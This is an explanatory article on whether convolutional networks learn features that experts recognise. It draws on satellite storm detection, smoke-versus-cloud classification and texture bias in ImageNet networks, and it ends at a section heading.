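# Do convolutional networks learn features that experts recognise? Evidence from satellite and geophysical data

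## What a convolutional network learns and what counts as a recognisable feature

A convolutional network is a neural network that slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, over an image to detect local patterns. Scientists use these networks on photographs, medical scans and data about the Earth, such as satellite images of clouds, radar scans of storms and seismic images of buried rock. The researcher supplies the images and an answer to predict for each, and an automatic training procedure finds the weights, so nobody has to tell the network which patterns to use.

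Researchers who examine a trained network often report that it responds to patterns a specialist would recognise. One network, trained on satellite images and a radar map of where the storms were, appears to have learned to use the bubbling look of growing cloud tops, which forecasters also use. A network that relies on the visible signs of a strong storm has a fair chance of working over an ocean where there is no radar, while one that relies on a coincidental pattern in its training data may fail there without warning. To judge such reports, readers need some knowledge of the arithmetic inside the network and some care with the words "learned" and "feature".

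### Filters, layers and training

A convolutional filter multiplies each pixel by the weight in the same position and adds up the results. For example, the filter (−1, 2, −1) applied to the flat strip (5, 5, 5) gives −5 + 10 − 5 = 0, while the bumpy strip (5, 9, 5) gives −5 + 18 − 5 = 8. A brighter flat strip still gives 0, and so does one that brightens steadily, such as (5, 7, 9). The filter therefore responds to bumps but not to overall brightness or a steady slope, which makes it a crude detector of texture. It also gives 4 for the strip (5, 9, 9), which might be the edge of a bright cloud, so the network needs further filters to tell an edge from a bump.

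Image processing used filters of this kind long before neural networks did, with weights that people chose. Lee, Kummerow and Zupanski (2021), in *A simplified method for the detection of convection using high-resolution imagery*, measured the lumpiness of cloud tops with the Sobel operator, a pair of 3 by 3 filters that compute how steeply brightness changes at each pixel. Flat cloud gave low values, lumpy cloud higher ones and cloud edges the highest, so they kept only the values between 0.4 and 0.9. A convolutional layer does the same kind of sum, but training adjusts its weights to suit the task, as Lee, Kummerow and Ebert-Uphoff (2021) explain in *Applying machine learning methods to detect convection using Geostationary Operational Environmental Satellite-16*.

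A filter in a real network usually covers 3 by 3 pixels in every input channel at once. A channel is one version of the image, such as visible or infrared. The filter slides across every position to produce a map of its outputs, and a layer has many filters, each with its own map. An activation function then transforms each value in the maps, often by replacing negative numbers with zero. McGovern, Lagerquist and colleagues (2019) note in *Making the Black Box More Transparent* that without a nonlinear step like this, the network could learn only linear relationships. The next layer slides its own filters over these maps, so it can respond to combinations, such as many bumps close together inside a cold patch.

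Pooling layers shrink the maps. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, which discards that value's exact position within the block and lets later filters cover a larger area of the input. The area a filter draws on is its receptive field. Two stacked 3 by 3 filters draw on 5 by 5 pixels of the input, and a third, placed after one pooling step, draws on 10 by 10. In GREMLIN, a network that estimates radar echoes from satellite images of 256 by 256 pixels, each output value can depend on at most 48 by 48 of those pixels, according to *Evaluation, Tuning and Interpretation of Neural Networks for Meteorological Applications* (2020). The central pixels have most of the influence, so the effective field is smaller still. This gives a simple check on any claim about features, because a network cannot use the whole of a pattern wider than its receptive field.

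The final layers depend on the task. A network that gives one answer per image usually ends in dense layers, in which every input contributes to every output. The tornado network that McGovern and colleagues examined reduces a 32 by 32 grid of 12 radar variables to 6,400 numbers, and then to a single probability. A network that produces a map instead has upsampling layers, which restore the original image size.

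Training normally starts from random weights. The network makes a prediction, and a loss function measures how wrong it is. Gradient descent then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The cycle repeats over thousands of examples.

The three-pixel strip shows how this procedure can produce a texture detector from labels that only say which strip is a storm. For simplicity, the three weights start at zero. The bumpy strip is labelled 1, for "storm", the flat strip is labelled 0, and the loss is the squared error. Corrections from the bumpy strip raise all three weights, the middle one most because the middle pixel is brightest. Corrections from the flat strip lower all three equally. With small steps the weights settle at (−1/8, 1/4, −1/8), which is the bump filter from above divided by eight.

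If we replace the flat cloud with dark ground, (0, 0, 0), and train again, the weights settle at about (0.04, 0.07, 0.04). This filter fits its training data perfectly, scoring the storm 1 and the ground 0, but it detects brightness, and it gives the flat cloud (5, 5, 5) a score of 0.73. The storm and the training procedure were the same in both runs, so the learned feature changed because the examples offered a different contrast.

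The loss function also affects what a network learns. Strong radar echoes are rare, and GREMLIN badly underestimated them when trained with plain squared error. Its developers tried 45 ways of giving strong echoes more weight before choosing one.

### Three meanings of "without supervision"

Authors who write that a network found a feature by itself may have any of three arrangements in mind.

In some studies, people label whole images and leave the features unmarked. *A Deep-Learning Model for Automated Detection of Intense Midlatitude Convection* (2020) describes a network trained to separate intense storms from ordinary ones, using more than 220,000 satellite images that people had labelled. For *Automatic detection of overshooting tops and their properties from visible satellite channels* (2025), by contrast, experts located about 10,000 overshooting tops by hand for the training set.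 These are the domes that strong storms push up through their own cloud tops. The network detects up to 97% of them when their shadows are visible. This is a good result, but the network did not discover the domes itself, because it was trained to find them.

In other studies, the labels come from another instrument. Lee and colleagues took theirs from the Multi-Radar Multi-Sensor system, a US product that combines radar with other observations and sorts precipitation into types. Such labels take little work to produce, though they may not match the target exactly. Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, wanted to find overshooting tops but used radar-based flags for storm cells, because marking the tops by hand is so laborious. A computer simulation can also supply the labels. It calculates the size of the hail, for example, and the network has to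 predict that size from the simulated storm.

Self-supervised learning uses no outside labels. The model learns from a task built from the data, such as rebuilding an image from a compressed or partly hidden version. This is appealing partly because labels for physical quantities often require field or laboratory measurements. Many geo-foundation models, which are large general-purpose models of Earth observations, are first trained this way, and *PiCo* (2026) reports more than 150 such models.

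A match with expert knowledge means something different depending on whether a network learns from human labels, radar labels or no labels. People who call a storm intense have presumably noticed its domes and plumes, so a network that uses these features may have learned its labellers' habits. Radar detects rain and hail but not the appearance of the cloud top, so a network with radar labels that uses cloud texture has found a link that the labels did not already contain, which is more impressive. People still influence what such a network learns, since Lee and colleagues chose image sequences as input because humans find them useful for spotting bubbling. Without labels, the network only has to reproduce pixels, and people later judge whether its groupings correspond to anything a specialist would name.

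### Three claims about a feature

The claim that "the network learned to recognise overshooting tops" also has a weaker and a stronger sense, and evidence for the weaker sense often does not support the stronger one.

The most modest claim is that the network contains information about the feature. Researchers test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the frozen network's internal values whether the feature is present in an image. *PiCo* takes this approach with geo-foundation models and tries to connect their internal representations to the physical processes behind the observations. A probe shows that the information is there if it works on new images and beats the same probe on raw pixels or on an untrained network, since even random filters preserve much of an image. It does not show that the network uses the information. For example, a network could compute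 both the bump filter and the average brightness, then give brightness a weight of zero in its last step. A probe would recover brightness perfectly even though it had no effect on the prediction.

To claim that the output depends on a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes. A permutation test shuffles one input among the examples and measures how much skill the model loses. Ablation removes an input, a part of the network or a kind of information. Both methods can mislead when inputs overlap. McGovern and colleagues point out that if one input is always twice another, either can look unimportant on its own because the other still carries the information. Attribution maps, which score each pixel by its estimated influence on one prediction, are easier to produce but give weaker evidence. The simplest kind shows saliency, the effect of a very small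 change in each pixel, and the pixels with the highest saliency need not be the ones that mattered most for the original prediction. *Strategic Governance of AI Models in Earth Science* (2026) favours separating the model's internal activity into distinct features and removing them one at a time.

The strongest claim is that the network has learned the feature experts mean, rather than something that merely accompanies it. The brightness filter above would not meet this standard. Its output depends on brightness, but anyone who tested it only on bumpy storms and bare ground could easily believe it had learned texture. Mitchell and colleagues call a correlation spurious when it exists in the data set but does not represent the system that the data are meant to describe. Exposing a spurious correlation requires examples in which the two features point to different answers. The formal definition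 of a shortcut in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) compares two features by the model's performance on such conflicting samples. For storm clouds, a conflicting sample could be a bright, smooth cloud, which researchers can find in the archive, create by editing an image, or simulate. Data from another region or season may also work if the correlation does not hold there.

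High accuracy on ordinary test data is no substitute, because the two features agree in that data. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) gives an example from Lorenz-63, a small system of equations in which the true influence of each input can be calculated. The network's sensitivities were sometimes furthest from the true ones where its forecasts were best. No such calculation exists for a satellite image, so the comparison depends on expert judgement about what the features are and what causes them.

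### What forecasters look for at the top of a storm

The thunderstorm studies rely mainly on visible and infrared satellite images. A visible channel records reflected sunlight, so it is of no use at night. An infrared channel records emitted heat, which is converted into a brightness temperature. For thick cloud, this is roughly the temperature of the cloud top, and colder tops are generally higher. On GOES-16, a US weather satellite in geostationary orbit, the sharpest visible channel has pixels 0.5 km wide, and the infrared channels have pixels 2 km wide.

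Both channels show almost only the cloud top, whereas ground radar detects the rain and hail inside. Radar reflectivity, the strength of the returning echo measured in dBZ, rises with the size and number of the particles. The threshold for counting an echo as a thunderstorm is partly a convention. Those that Lee and colleagues review for their hand-built method range from 28 dBZ, in a US forecast model, to 50 dBZ. Radar coverage is poor over mountains and mostly absent over oceans, so meteorologists would like to get the same information from satellites.

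A thunderstorm grows because moist air rises and its water vapour condenses, releasing latent heat that keeps the air buoyant. The air keeps rising until it nears the tropopause, the boundary between the weather layer and the stratosphere. There it spreads sideways into a broad, flat sheet called the anvil. Several of the signs forecasters use are disturbances of the anvil.

An overshooting top forms when the updraft is strong enough to rise past the tropopause and push a dome of cloud above the anvil. Rising air expands and cools, so the dome is usually a cold spot in infrared images. In visible images it is a lump, often with a shadow. The dome's height is the shadow's length times the tangent of the sun's elevation, so a 4 km shadow with the sun 30 degrees up means a dome about 2.3 km high. Overshooting tops are common, and most bring no severe weather.

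The above-anvil cirrus plume is a streamer of ice cloud that trails downwind from an overshooting top, above the anvil. It is rarer than the overshooting top and a stronger sign of severe weather. Bedka, Murillo and colleagues (2018), in *The Above-Anvil Cirrus Plume*, tracked 4,583 storms, of which 405 had plumes. On average, storms with plumes had 14 times as many severe weather reports as those without, and the plume appeared 31 minutes before the severe weather.

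Wind seems to determine which storms produce an above-anvil cirrus plume. Homeyer, McAuliffe and Bedka (2017), in *On the Development of Above-Anvil Cirrus Plumes in Extratropical Convection*, compared 34 storms with plumes and 41 without, all of which had risen through the tropopause. The storms with plumes met stronger winds aloft relative to their own motion. In the paper's simulations, the plumes came from breaking gravity waves, which are ripples in the air that overturn and carry ice upward. O'Neill, Orf and colleagues (2021), in *Hydraulic jump dynamics above supercell thunderstorms*, simulated the process in finer detail. The overshooting top obstructs the wind as a mountain would. Air plunges down its far side and, if the wind is strong enough, forms a hydraulic jump, a sudden change from fast flow to slow, turbulent flow. A relative wind of 33.7 metres per second produced a steady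 plume, but one of 14.5 metres per second did not.

The cold-U pattern, also called cold-V or enhanced-V, is an arc of cold cloud around a warmer patch in the infrared image. Its cause is not fully settled. One hypothesis is that the warm patch is the plume itself, which has taken on the temperature of the warmer stratosphere and hides the cold anvil beneath. Setvák and Rabin, in *MSG Observations of Deep Convective Storms*, checked this against a Czech storm of June 2003. The outlines of the plume and warm patch corresponded well at 11:55, but later the warm patch was wider than the plume. The cold-U had also appeared half an hour before any plume was visible. Evidence from storms on 13 days in 2005 was similarly mixed. Sinking air may contribute, since in the simulation by O'Neill and colleagues stratospheric air warmed by more than 25 degrees as it descended behind the dome. Some plumes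 have no warm patch. Murillo and Homeyer (2022), in *What Determines Above-Anvil Cirrus Plume Infrared Temperature?*, compared 89 warm plumes with 89 cold ones and found that the cold ones occurred mostly in tropical environments, where the tropopause is higher.

Bubbling texture is the lumpy look of a growing storm's cloud top. A mature storm can no longer grow much in height, but latent heat keeps pushing new lumps of cloud up into its top. The lumps are small, so they show best in the 0.5 km visible images, and according to *Tools for Extracting Spatio-Temporal Patterns in Meteorological Image Sequences* (2022) they stand out much more in a sequence than in a still. Mitchell and colleagues measured the texture with a contrast statistic that averages the squared difference between neighbouring pixels. For the strips above, it is 16 for (5, 9, 5) and 0 for (5, 5, 5). But thick cloud on top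 can smooth out the lumps, which is largely why the hand-built method of Lee and colleagues missed 54.7% of the storm areas in the radar product.

The intense updraft causes all these signs, as EUMeTrain's *Further examples*, a training page for forecasters, points out. They therefore tend to occur together, which makes the strongest claim about features hard to test on thunderstorms. A network that uses only cold cloud tops will mostly pick out the same storms as one that uses bubbling. Murillo and Homeyer's cold plumes are valuable because they are natural conflicting samples, which a network that had learned the warm patch instead of the plume should miss.

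### How the studies score predictions

Most storm networks output a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel or image, and the user picks the threshold above which that number counts as a storm. The table gives invented results for one network at two thresholds, in an example where 100 of 1,000 pixels contain a storm.

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
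| 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 880 |
| 0.3 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 820 |

The probability of detection is the share of real storms that the network catches, hits / (hits + misses). It is 0.60 at the higher threshold and 0.80 at the lower. The false alarm ratio is the share of the network's storm predictions that are wrong, false alarms / (hits + false alarms), and it rises from 0.25 to 0.50 when the threshold is lowered. The critical success index accounts for both kinds of error, hits / (hits + misses + false alarms), and falls from 0.50 to 0.44. By that measure the lower threshold is worse, though a forecaster who is more worried about missing a tornado than about false alarms might prefer it.

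The ROC curve plots the probability of detection at every threshold against the share of storm-free pixels that the network wrongly flags (20 of 900 and then 80 of 900 in the table). The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen storm pixel gets a higher output than a randomly chosen storm-free one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Easy cases inflate this area. If 9,000 clear-sky pixels that the network correctly rejects are added, the share of wrongly flagged pixels at the lower threshold drops from 8.9% to 0.8%, while the critical success index does not change.

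Comparing scores from different papers also requires care, because satellite and radar view a storm from different angles and authors allow for some displacement. Lee and colleagues counted a detection by their hand-built method as a hit if the radar product had a storm within 5 km, but allowed 2.5 km for the neural network. With the 5 km allowance, they reported a probability of detection of 45.3% and a false alarm ratio of 14.4% for the hand-built method.

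## Bubbling cloud tops learned from radar labels

Forecasters want to start their short-term weather models with heating wherever convection, the rapid rise of warm, moist air, is already under way. Over land, they can locate convection by radar. Lee and colleagues trained a neural network to locate it from GOES-16 satellite images alone. Lee's dissertation, *Using GOES-16 ABI Data to Detect Convection, Estimate Latent Heating*, describes the goal as mimicking what radars do over land. In training, the network had only the images and a radar map to match, and the researchers afterwards tried to work out which cloud features it relied on.

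### The images, the labels and the network

Each example covers a 64 by 64 km tile. The input is five visible and five infrared images of the tile, taken at two-minute intervals over eight minutes. Each visible image has 128 by 128 pixels, and each infrared image has 32 by 32. Lee and colleagues expected the bubbling to appear in the visible images. They added the infrared images because low cumulus clouds can look as bright as storm tops but are much warmer.

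The radar product assigns its seven precipitation types based on the strength of the echo at several heights and the total liquid in the column. The researchers counted convective rain, hail and a tropical mix that includes convective rain as convection. They left out snow and treated everything else, mostly stratiform rain (steadier rain from broad layers of cloud), as non-convective. A pixel got the label 1 if the product marked it as convective at any of the five times. The researchers also corrected for parallax, the apparent shift in a tall cloud's position when the satellite views it at an angle, by assuming every cloud top was 10 km high.

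The data came from 20 weather events over the central and eastern United States between May and August of 2019 or 2020. Ten events were used for training, five for validation (checking the network during development) and five for testing. Of the 19,987 training tiles, the researchers kept only the 10,019 with rain, so that the network had to separate storm cores from the stratiform cloud around them. This choice probably made the network rely more on texture, as the contrast with flat cloud did in the three-pixel example.

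The network is an encoder-decoder. The encoder alternates pairs of convolutional layers with max pooling until the 128 by 128 grid has shrunk to 8 by 8, and the decoder expands it back to full size for the output map. The infrared images enter after the second pooling step, when the maps from the visible images have shrunk to the infrared images' 32 by 32 grid. At the narrowest point the receptive field is 140 pixels wide, wider than the whole tile, so the network could in principle use anything from fine texture to the outline of an entire storm.

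The network could also use motion. Each filter in the first layer covers 3 by 3 pixels in all five visible images, so it has 45 weights. A filter with positive weights for the last image and negative weights for the first would respond to change. But a cloud top that drifts at 20 metres per second moves 2.4 km in two minutes, or about five pixels, which is too far for a first-layer filter to span. Only deeper layers could match a lump in one image with the same lump in the next.

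Lee and colleagues first trained the network with the squared error, which penalises misses and false alarms equally. Once the error stopped improving, they added a second penalty for pixels where the output was too low. The total penalty for an output of 0.4 at a storm pixel then became 0.36 + 0.6 = 0.96, while the penalty for an output of 0.6 at a storm-free pixel stayed at 0.36. This second stage raised the best critical success index only from 0.61 to 0.62, but it made the result less sensitive to the choice of threshold.

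In Lee and colleagues' full results, the network scored best at a threshold of 0.35, where it detected 76.9% of the convective pixels and 24.0% of its detections were false alarms. At a threshold of 0.5, it detected 68.6% with 17.7% false alarms, and at 0.95, it detected 45.8% with 8.0% false alarms. The earlier hand-built method detected about the same share as the network did at 0.95 but raised more false alarms, despite its more generous distance allowance. The two methods were tested on different storms, so the comparison is rough, but the network seems to have extracted more information from the images than fixed thresholds for brightness, temperature and lumpiness did.

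### Reading the hits and misses

To find out what the network had learned, Lee and colleagues compared its map with the radar map in two scenes and looked for features that the detected clouds shared and the missed ones lacked. They describe both scenes as test data, but their list of events includes both in the validation data. The network had not trained on either scene, though they had used the validation data to decide when to end the first stage of training.

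| Scene | Threshold | Convection detected | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2019 | 0.5 | 51.4% | 11.0% |
| 20 August 2019 | 0.3 | 67.7% | 15.0% |
| 24 May 2019 | 0.5 | 89.0% | 11.0% |
| 24 May 2019 | 0.3 | 95.7% | 23.9% |

In the May scene, severe storms over Texas, Oklahoma and Kansas had clearly bubbling tops almost everywhere. In the August scene, a rainy low-pressure system, some convective clouds bubbled, such as those over Indiana, and others did not, such as some over Lake Michigan. With the same threshold and false alarm ratio, the network found a much larger share of the convection in the scene with more bubbling. When the researchers lowered the threshold for the August scene, most of the extra detections were in areas that bubbled less.

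They then examined six tiles from the August scene. In two, the network found the convection at both thresholds, and in one of these, which had an overshooting top, the output at 0.5 closely matched the bubbling area. In two others, where the bubbling was weaker, it found the convection only at 0.3. In the last two, it missed convection at both thresholds. One of these had a long rainband that the radar product classified as convective, under cloud that was bright but smooth. Lee and colleagues conclude that the network "mostly looks for the bubbling feature". They think it also learned to use brightness or low temperature, because at 0.3 it correctly flagged one region that did not bubble.

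The bright, smooth rainband is the most useful of these tiles because it is a naturally occurring case in which brightness and texture conflict. A network that relied on brightness alone should have flagged it. But Lee and colleagues show only the visible image of each missed tile, so the smooth cloud may also have been warmer than the cloud the network detected. In that case, a network that relied on cold cloud tops would have missed it too. They also judged the bubbling by eye in a handful of tiles, and they had designed the inputs expecting bubbling to matter.

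Some of the false alarms at the lower threshold in the May scene were young clouds that the radar product still classed as stratiform because their echoes were weak. The product classed them as convective from 19:12, twelve minutes after the time of the scene. The training labels presumably contained the same delay, which would have pushed the network somewhat towards classing young storms as stratiform. Lee and colleagues raise this concern and suggest that mature storms were common enough in the training data to outweigh the effect. If they are right, the network had learned a feature that young and mature storms share, which could be bubbling but could also be a cold or bright top.

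In a Texas-region storm that both the network and the radar product detected, the researchers were surprised to find the network's output slightly to the right of the bubbling core, partly over the cloud's shadow. The radar label was offset in the same way. An offset in the label is unsurprising, since wind shear tilts storms and the rain need not fall directly below the bubbling. The fixed parallax correction may have contributed too, because a storm top at 15 km needs a larger correction than one at 10 km. Lee and colleagues infer that the network had learned the displacement and was predicting where radar would find the storm. This is an advantage for a forecast model, but it means that the output is not a map of bubbling, even if bubbling is the main evidence behind it.

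The shadow could be part of that evidence. Seven of the ten training events began at 19:00 UTC or later, which is afternoon in the central United States, so shadows would often have fallen to the east, or the right of the image. A network could place its output to the right of the core because it had learned either a fixed shift or to look for convection in shadows. Flipping a tile from left to right would distinguish the two explanations, since a network with a fixed shift would still place its output to the right of the core, while one that relied on shadows would place it to the left.

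### Retraining on fewer inputs

Lee and colleagues also trained new networks of the same design with some of the inputs missing. Performance fell markedly without the infrared images, and slightly when the networks had both channels but only one image from each. Networks given two images eight minutes apart, or three images four minutes apart, did about as well as those given all five.

The drop in performance without infrared is consistent with the bubbling explanation. Fields of low cumulus are lumpy too, so a network with only visible images would have trouble separating them from storm tops by either texture or brightness. But the drop also shows that visible texture is not enough and that the network relies substantially on temperature. The experiment therefore does not establish that the network relies "mostly" on bubbling.

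The results for image sequences fit poorly with the more specific claim that the network learned to recognise bubbling. Bubbling is movement, which is why the researchers supplied sequences, yet the network did nearly as well with one image as with five. Lee and colleagues suggest that their fairly simple network could not make full use of the sequence, and they propose designs with a built-in memory for earlier images. This is plausible, given how far a cloud moves between images. Either way, the network they trained probably relied mainly on the lumpy look of the cloud top in a still image, if it relied on bubbling at all.

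Retraining also measures how well a network can do after adapting to the loss of an input, which is slightly different from how much the original network relied on that input. Suppose the original network relied heavily on changes between images. A new network given only one image could learn to use still texture instead and score almost as well, which would make motion look unimportant. To find out what the original network used, the researchers would have to alter the images and run the same network on them without retraining.

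No run of either kind removed texture and kept brightness. A simple way to do this would be to replace each block of 8 by 8 visible pixels with its average, which would erase lumps smaller than about 4 km but leave large bright areas bright. If the trained network still found the May storms in such images, bubbling could hardly be its main feature. If it failed, the bubbling explanation would be much stronger, though the researchers would have to check that the network wasn't failing just because the images were unlike any it had seen. Researchers have run similar experiments on networks that classify photographs. The evidence that Lee and colleagues' network relies on bubbling comes from a few well-chosen tiles, which make the claim likely but not certain.

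### How to put a number on texture

A measure of texture would have strengthened the comparison of hits and misses, since the researchers could have checked whether detected storms were lumpier than missed ones of the same brightness and temperature. The contrast statistic from the previous section would have served. Researchers compute it from a grey-level co-occurrence matrix, which records, for a chosen direction, how often a pixel with grey level i has a neighbour with grey level j. Dividing by the total number of pairs turns each count into a share, p(i, j). The contrast of the patch is then

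contrast = Σ p(i, j) × (i − j)²,

where the sum runs over all combinations of grey levels.

If every pixel in a 4 by 4 patch has the value 5, all pairs are equal and the contrast is 0. If the values 5 and 9 alternate like the squares of a chessboard, every horizontal or vertical pair differs by 4, so the contrast in those directions is 4² = 16. Diagonal neighbours are equal, so both diagonal directions give 0. The average over the four directions is (16 + 16 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 8. Adding 100 to every pixel would make the patch much brighter but leave the contrast at 8.

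| Patch of 4 by 4 pixels | Mean | Standard deviation | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, all 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Chequered, 5 and 9 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Left half 5, right half 9 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Left half 5, right half 13 | 9 | 4 | 16 |

The patches in the last two rows have no lumps, only a single straight edge, but a sharp enough edge has higher contrast than the chequered patch. A high value therefore shows only that neighbouring pixels differ, and someone still has to check whether bubbling, a shadow or the rim of a cloud caused the difference.

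### A model with texture as a separate input

Mitchell, Lee, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues used this contrast measure in an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that is easier to inspect than a neural network. It takes a few numbers for each pixel and adds up their effects, so anyone can see what each number contributed.

The researchers prepared three numbers for each pixel of a 2 km grid. The first is brightness, which they averaged over 9 by 9 visible pixels to remove as much texture as possible. The second is the contrast of the visible image in a small surrounding tile, which they set to zero wherever the brightness temperature was above 250 K (about −23 °C). The third is the infrared brightness temperature. For each of these features, the model learns a function that works like a lookup table, and it learns a further table for each pair of features:

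score = intercept + f(brightness) + f(texture) + f(temperature) + three pair terms.

The standard formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts the score to a probability. In an invented example, the intercept is −4, brightness contributes 1, texture 2 and temperature 1.5, and the pair terms are zero. The score is then 0.5 and the probability 0.62, so the model reports a detection. Without texture's contribution, the score would be −1.5 and the probability 0.18. Training adjusts the single-feature functions in turn, in small steps, so that no feature is credited with most of the effect merely because it came first.

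Mitchell and colleagues trained the model on storms from the summers of 2021 and 2022. Their radar-based labels covered a much larger area than the overshooting tops they wanted to find, so they planned to compensate by editing the model after training. They could do this because each function is a table whose values a person can change without retraining.

The learned function for brightness treated bright cloud, but not dark areas, as a sign of convection, except for an odd spike at low brightness. The researchers first guessed that the spike represented the shadows of overshooting tops. When they checked which pixels it affected, they found small, low clouds and other dark areas, so they flattened the spike. Their guess was reasonable, and it would have been convincing for a network whose workings nobody could trace. The model did account for shadows in its pair terms, which raised the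 score for areas that were dark and textured or dark and cold.

The original texture function gave a positive score to every value above zero. The researchers had set texture to zero for all cloud warmer than 250 K and removed the convection labels there, so any value above zero also indicated that the cloud was cold. The positive scores are therefore weaker evidence that texture itself indicates convection, even though brightness and temperature were separate inputs. The researchers' edit made the function more selective by raising the scores for strong texture and giving weak texture a negative score.

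On the 2024 test data, the edits roughly doubled the share of labelled pixels that the model detected:

| Measure | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labelled pixels detected | 0.070 | 0.144 |
| Share of detections that were correct | 0.519 | 0.487 |
| Heidke skill score | 0.119 | 0.216 |

The Heidke score is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model. The published counts give a critical success index of about 0.13 after editing, far below the neural network's 0.62. The comparison is unfair to the boosting machine because of the mismatched labels. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, if 30 of 100 labelled pixels belong to overshooting tops, a perfect detector of overshooting tops would appear to miss 70. For the same reason, the higher score after editing does not show that the model became better at finding them. It made more than twice as many detections as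 before, and a lower threshold could have had a similar effect. Only a test against hand-marked overshooting tops could show whether the model improved. The set that experts marked for *Automatic detection of overshooting tops and their properties from visible satellite channels* covers Europe, as seen from a different satellite.

The model's mistakes follow from its inputs. In a scene of 30 May 2024, it confused overshooting tops with the cold-U patterns and above-anvil cirrus plumes around them, since all can be cold, bright and high in contrast. It also extended one detection to the right of the real overshooting top, where a plume put bright pixels next to dark ones without any bubbling, the same edge problem as in the table of patches. Mitchell and colleagues could trace this error to the contrast measure because they had defined it themselves. If the neural network of Lee and colleagues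 used a similar shortcut, a person looking at its hits and misses could easily conclude that it recognised bubbling, because storms with lumpy tops also have sharp edges and shadows.

### Smooth smoke and uneven cloud

Texture can also distinguish low cloud from thick smoke. The two have similar colours in satellite images, and NASA's standard products, which mostly test one pixel at a time, sometimes classify a whole smoke plume as cloud. A person can tell them apart because only the smoke looks smooth. In *Leveraging spatial textures, through machine learning, to identify aerosols*, Marais, Holz and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional networks to do the same in daytime images of the ocean.

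One of the co-authors made the labels by drawing boxes around examples of clear air, four kinds of cloud, and thick smoke, dust or pollution. Because a person chose these labels, a match with expert knowledge is less surprising than in the radar study. In one version, the researchers took a network already trained on ordinary internet photographs, left its filters unchanged and trained only the final classifier on satellite images. Marais and colleagues argue that this works because edges and degrees of smoothness occur in all kinds of images. In a second version, they also adjusted the filters using the satellite images, which is called fine-tuning.

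For comparison, they trained a simple classifier on only the mean and standard deviation of each of the three channels in a patch. These statistics ignore how the pixels are arranged. In the table of patches, the chequered patch and the patch with an edge between 5 and 9 have the same mean and standard deviation, so this classifier could not tell them apart, but a network could.

The simple classifier did surprisingly well on the test data. It misclassified 0.38% of the patches of 100 by 100 pixels, against 0.45% for the network with unchanged filters. On patches of 25 by 25 pixels, the fine-tuned network misclassified 0.11%, the simple classifier 4.08% and the network with unchanged filters 4.84%. All these error rates are probably too low, because of how the researchers split the data. They cut about 198,000 small patches from 753 labelled image areas, some 260 overlapping patches per area,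 and then divided them at random between training and testing. Many test patches must therefore have shared pixels with training patches. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by not splitting any weather event between training and testing.

The networks had a clearer advantage in four full scenes that Marais and colleagues chose because NASA's products had mistaken smoke or other aerosol for cloud. The fine-tuned network and the network with large patches both identified the thick plumes, while the simple classifier labelled parts of them as cloud. Two of the scenes had supplied no training or test patches. The researchers also compared the results with data from a satellite lidar, which uses a laser to detect thin layers of cloud and aerosol. The fine-tuned network recognised high ice cloud more accurately than the other methods, but the simple classifier was slightly better at finding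 thin aerosol.

Marais and colleagues attribute the success in the four scenes to texture. The comparison partly supports them, because the simple classifier had the same channels and lacked only the arrangement of the pixels. But a deep network can also combine colours in more complicated ways than a classifier with six numbers. A fairer control would be a network trained on patches with shuffled pixels, which would keep every colour and destroy the texture. The fine-tuned network's mistakes fit the texture explanation, since it labelled some edges of smoke plumes as cumulus or high ice cloud. An edge makes a patch of smoke look less smooth, and the labelling rules had kept most smoke edges out of the training data.

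## What image classifiers lose when texture, shape or colour is removed

Marais and colleagues could reuse a network trained on internet photographs because its filters already responded to texture. Since 2018, researchers have debated how heavily such networks rely on texture and whether people recognise things the same way. This debate has led to two kinds of experiment that would also suit images of storm clouds. One gives the network contradictory cues, and the other removes one cue and measures how much accuracy falls.

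### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested people and networks on 16 everyday categories, such as cats, cars and bottles. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was wider on line drawings. They may have needed texture, but unfamiliarity alone could also explain the gap, because silhouettes and line drawings look unlike anything in ImageNet and networks often fail on unfamiliar images.

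To avoid this problem, the researchers made more natural-looking images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used style transfer, which combines the layout of one picture with the surface patterns of a second. The shapes came from 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds. The textures came from 48 pictures, some of skin or fur and others of many copies of an object, such as a crowd of bottles. All four networks classified every source picture correctly. The researchers made five images for each pairing of the 16 shape and 16 texture categories, for a total of 1,280. In 1,200 of these, the shape and texture came from different categories.

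Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The resulting score, known as shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

| Who classified the images | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
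| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Other participants, whom the researchers asked to ignore shape and choose the texture, still showed a substantial shape bias.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. The network's design therefore does not force it to use texture. As with the three-pixel filter, what it learns depends on which features help classify the training examples. Another experiment suggests that texture is so useful in ordinary photographs because small patches are often enough to narrow down the category. A network with a receptive field of only 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only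 10.0% of repainted ones.

### Problems with the forced choice

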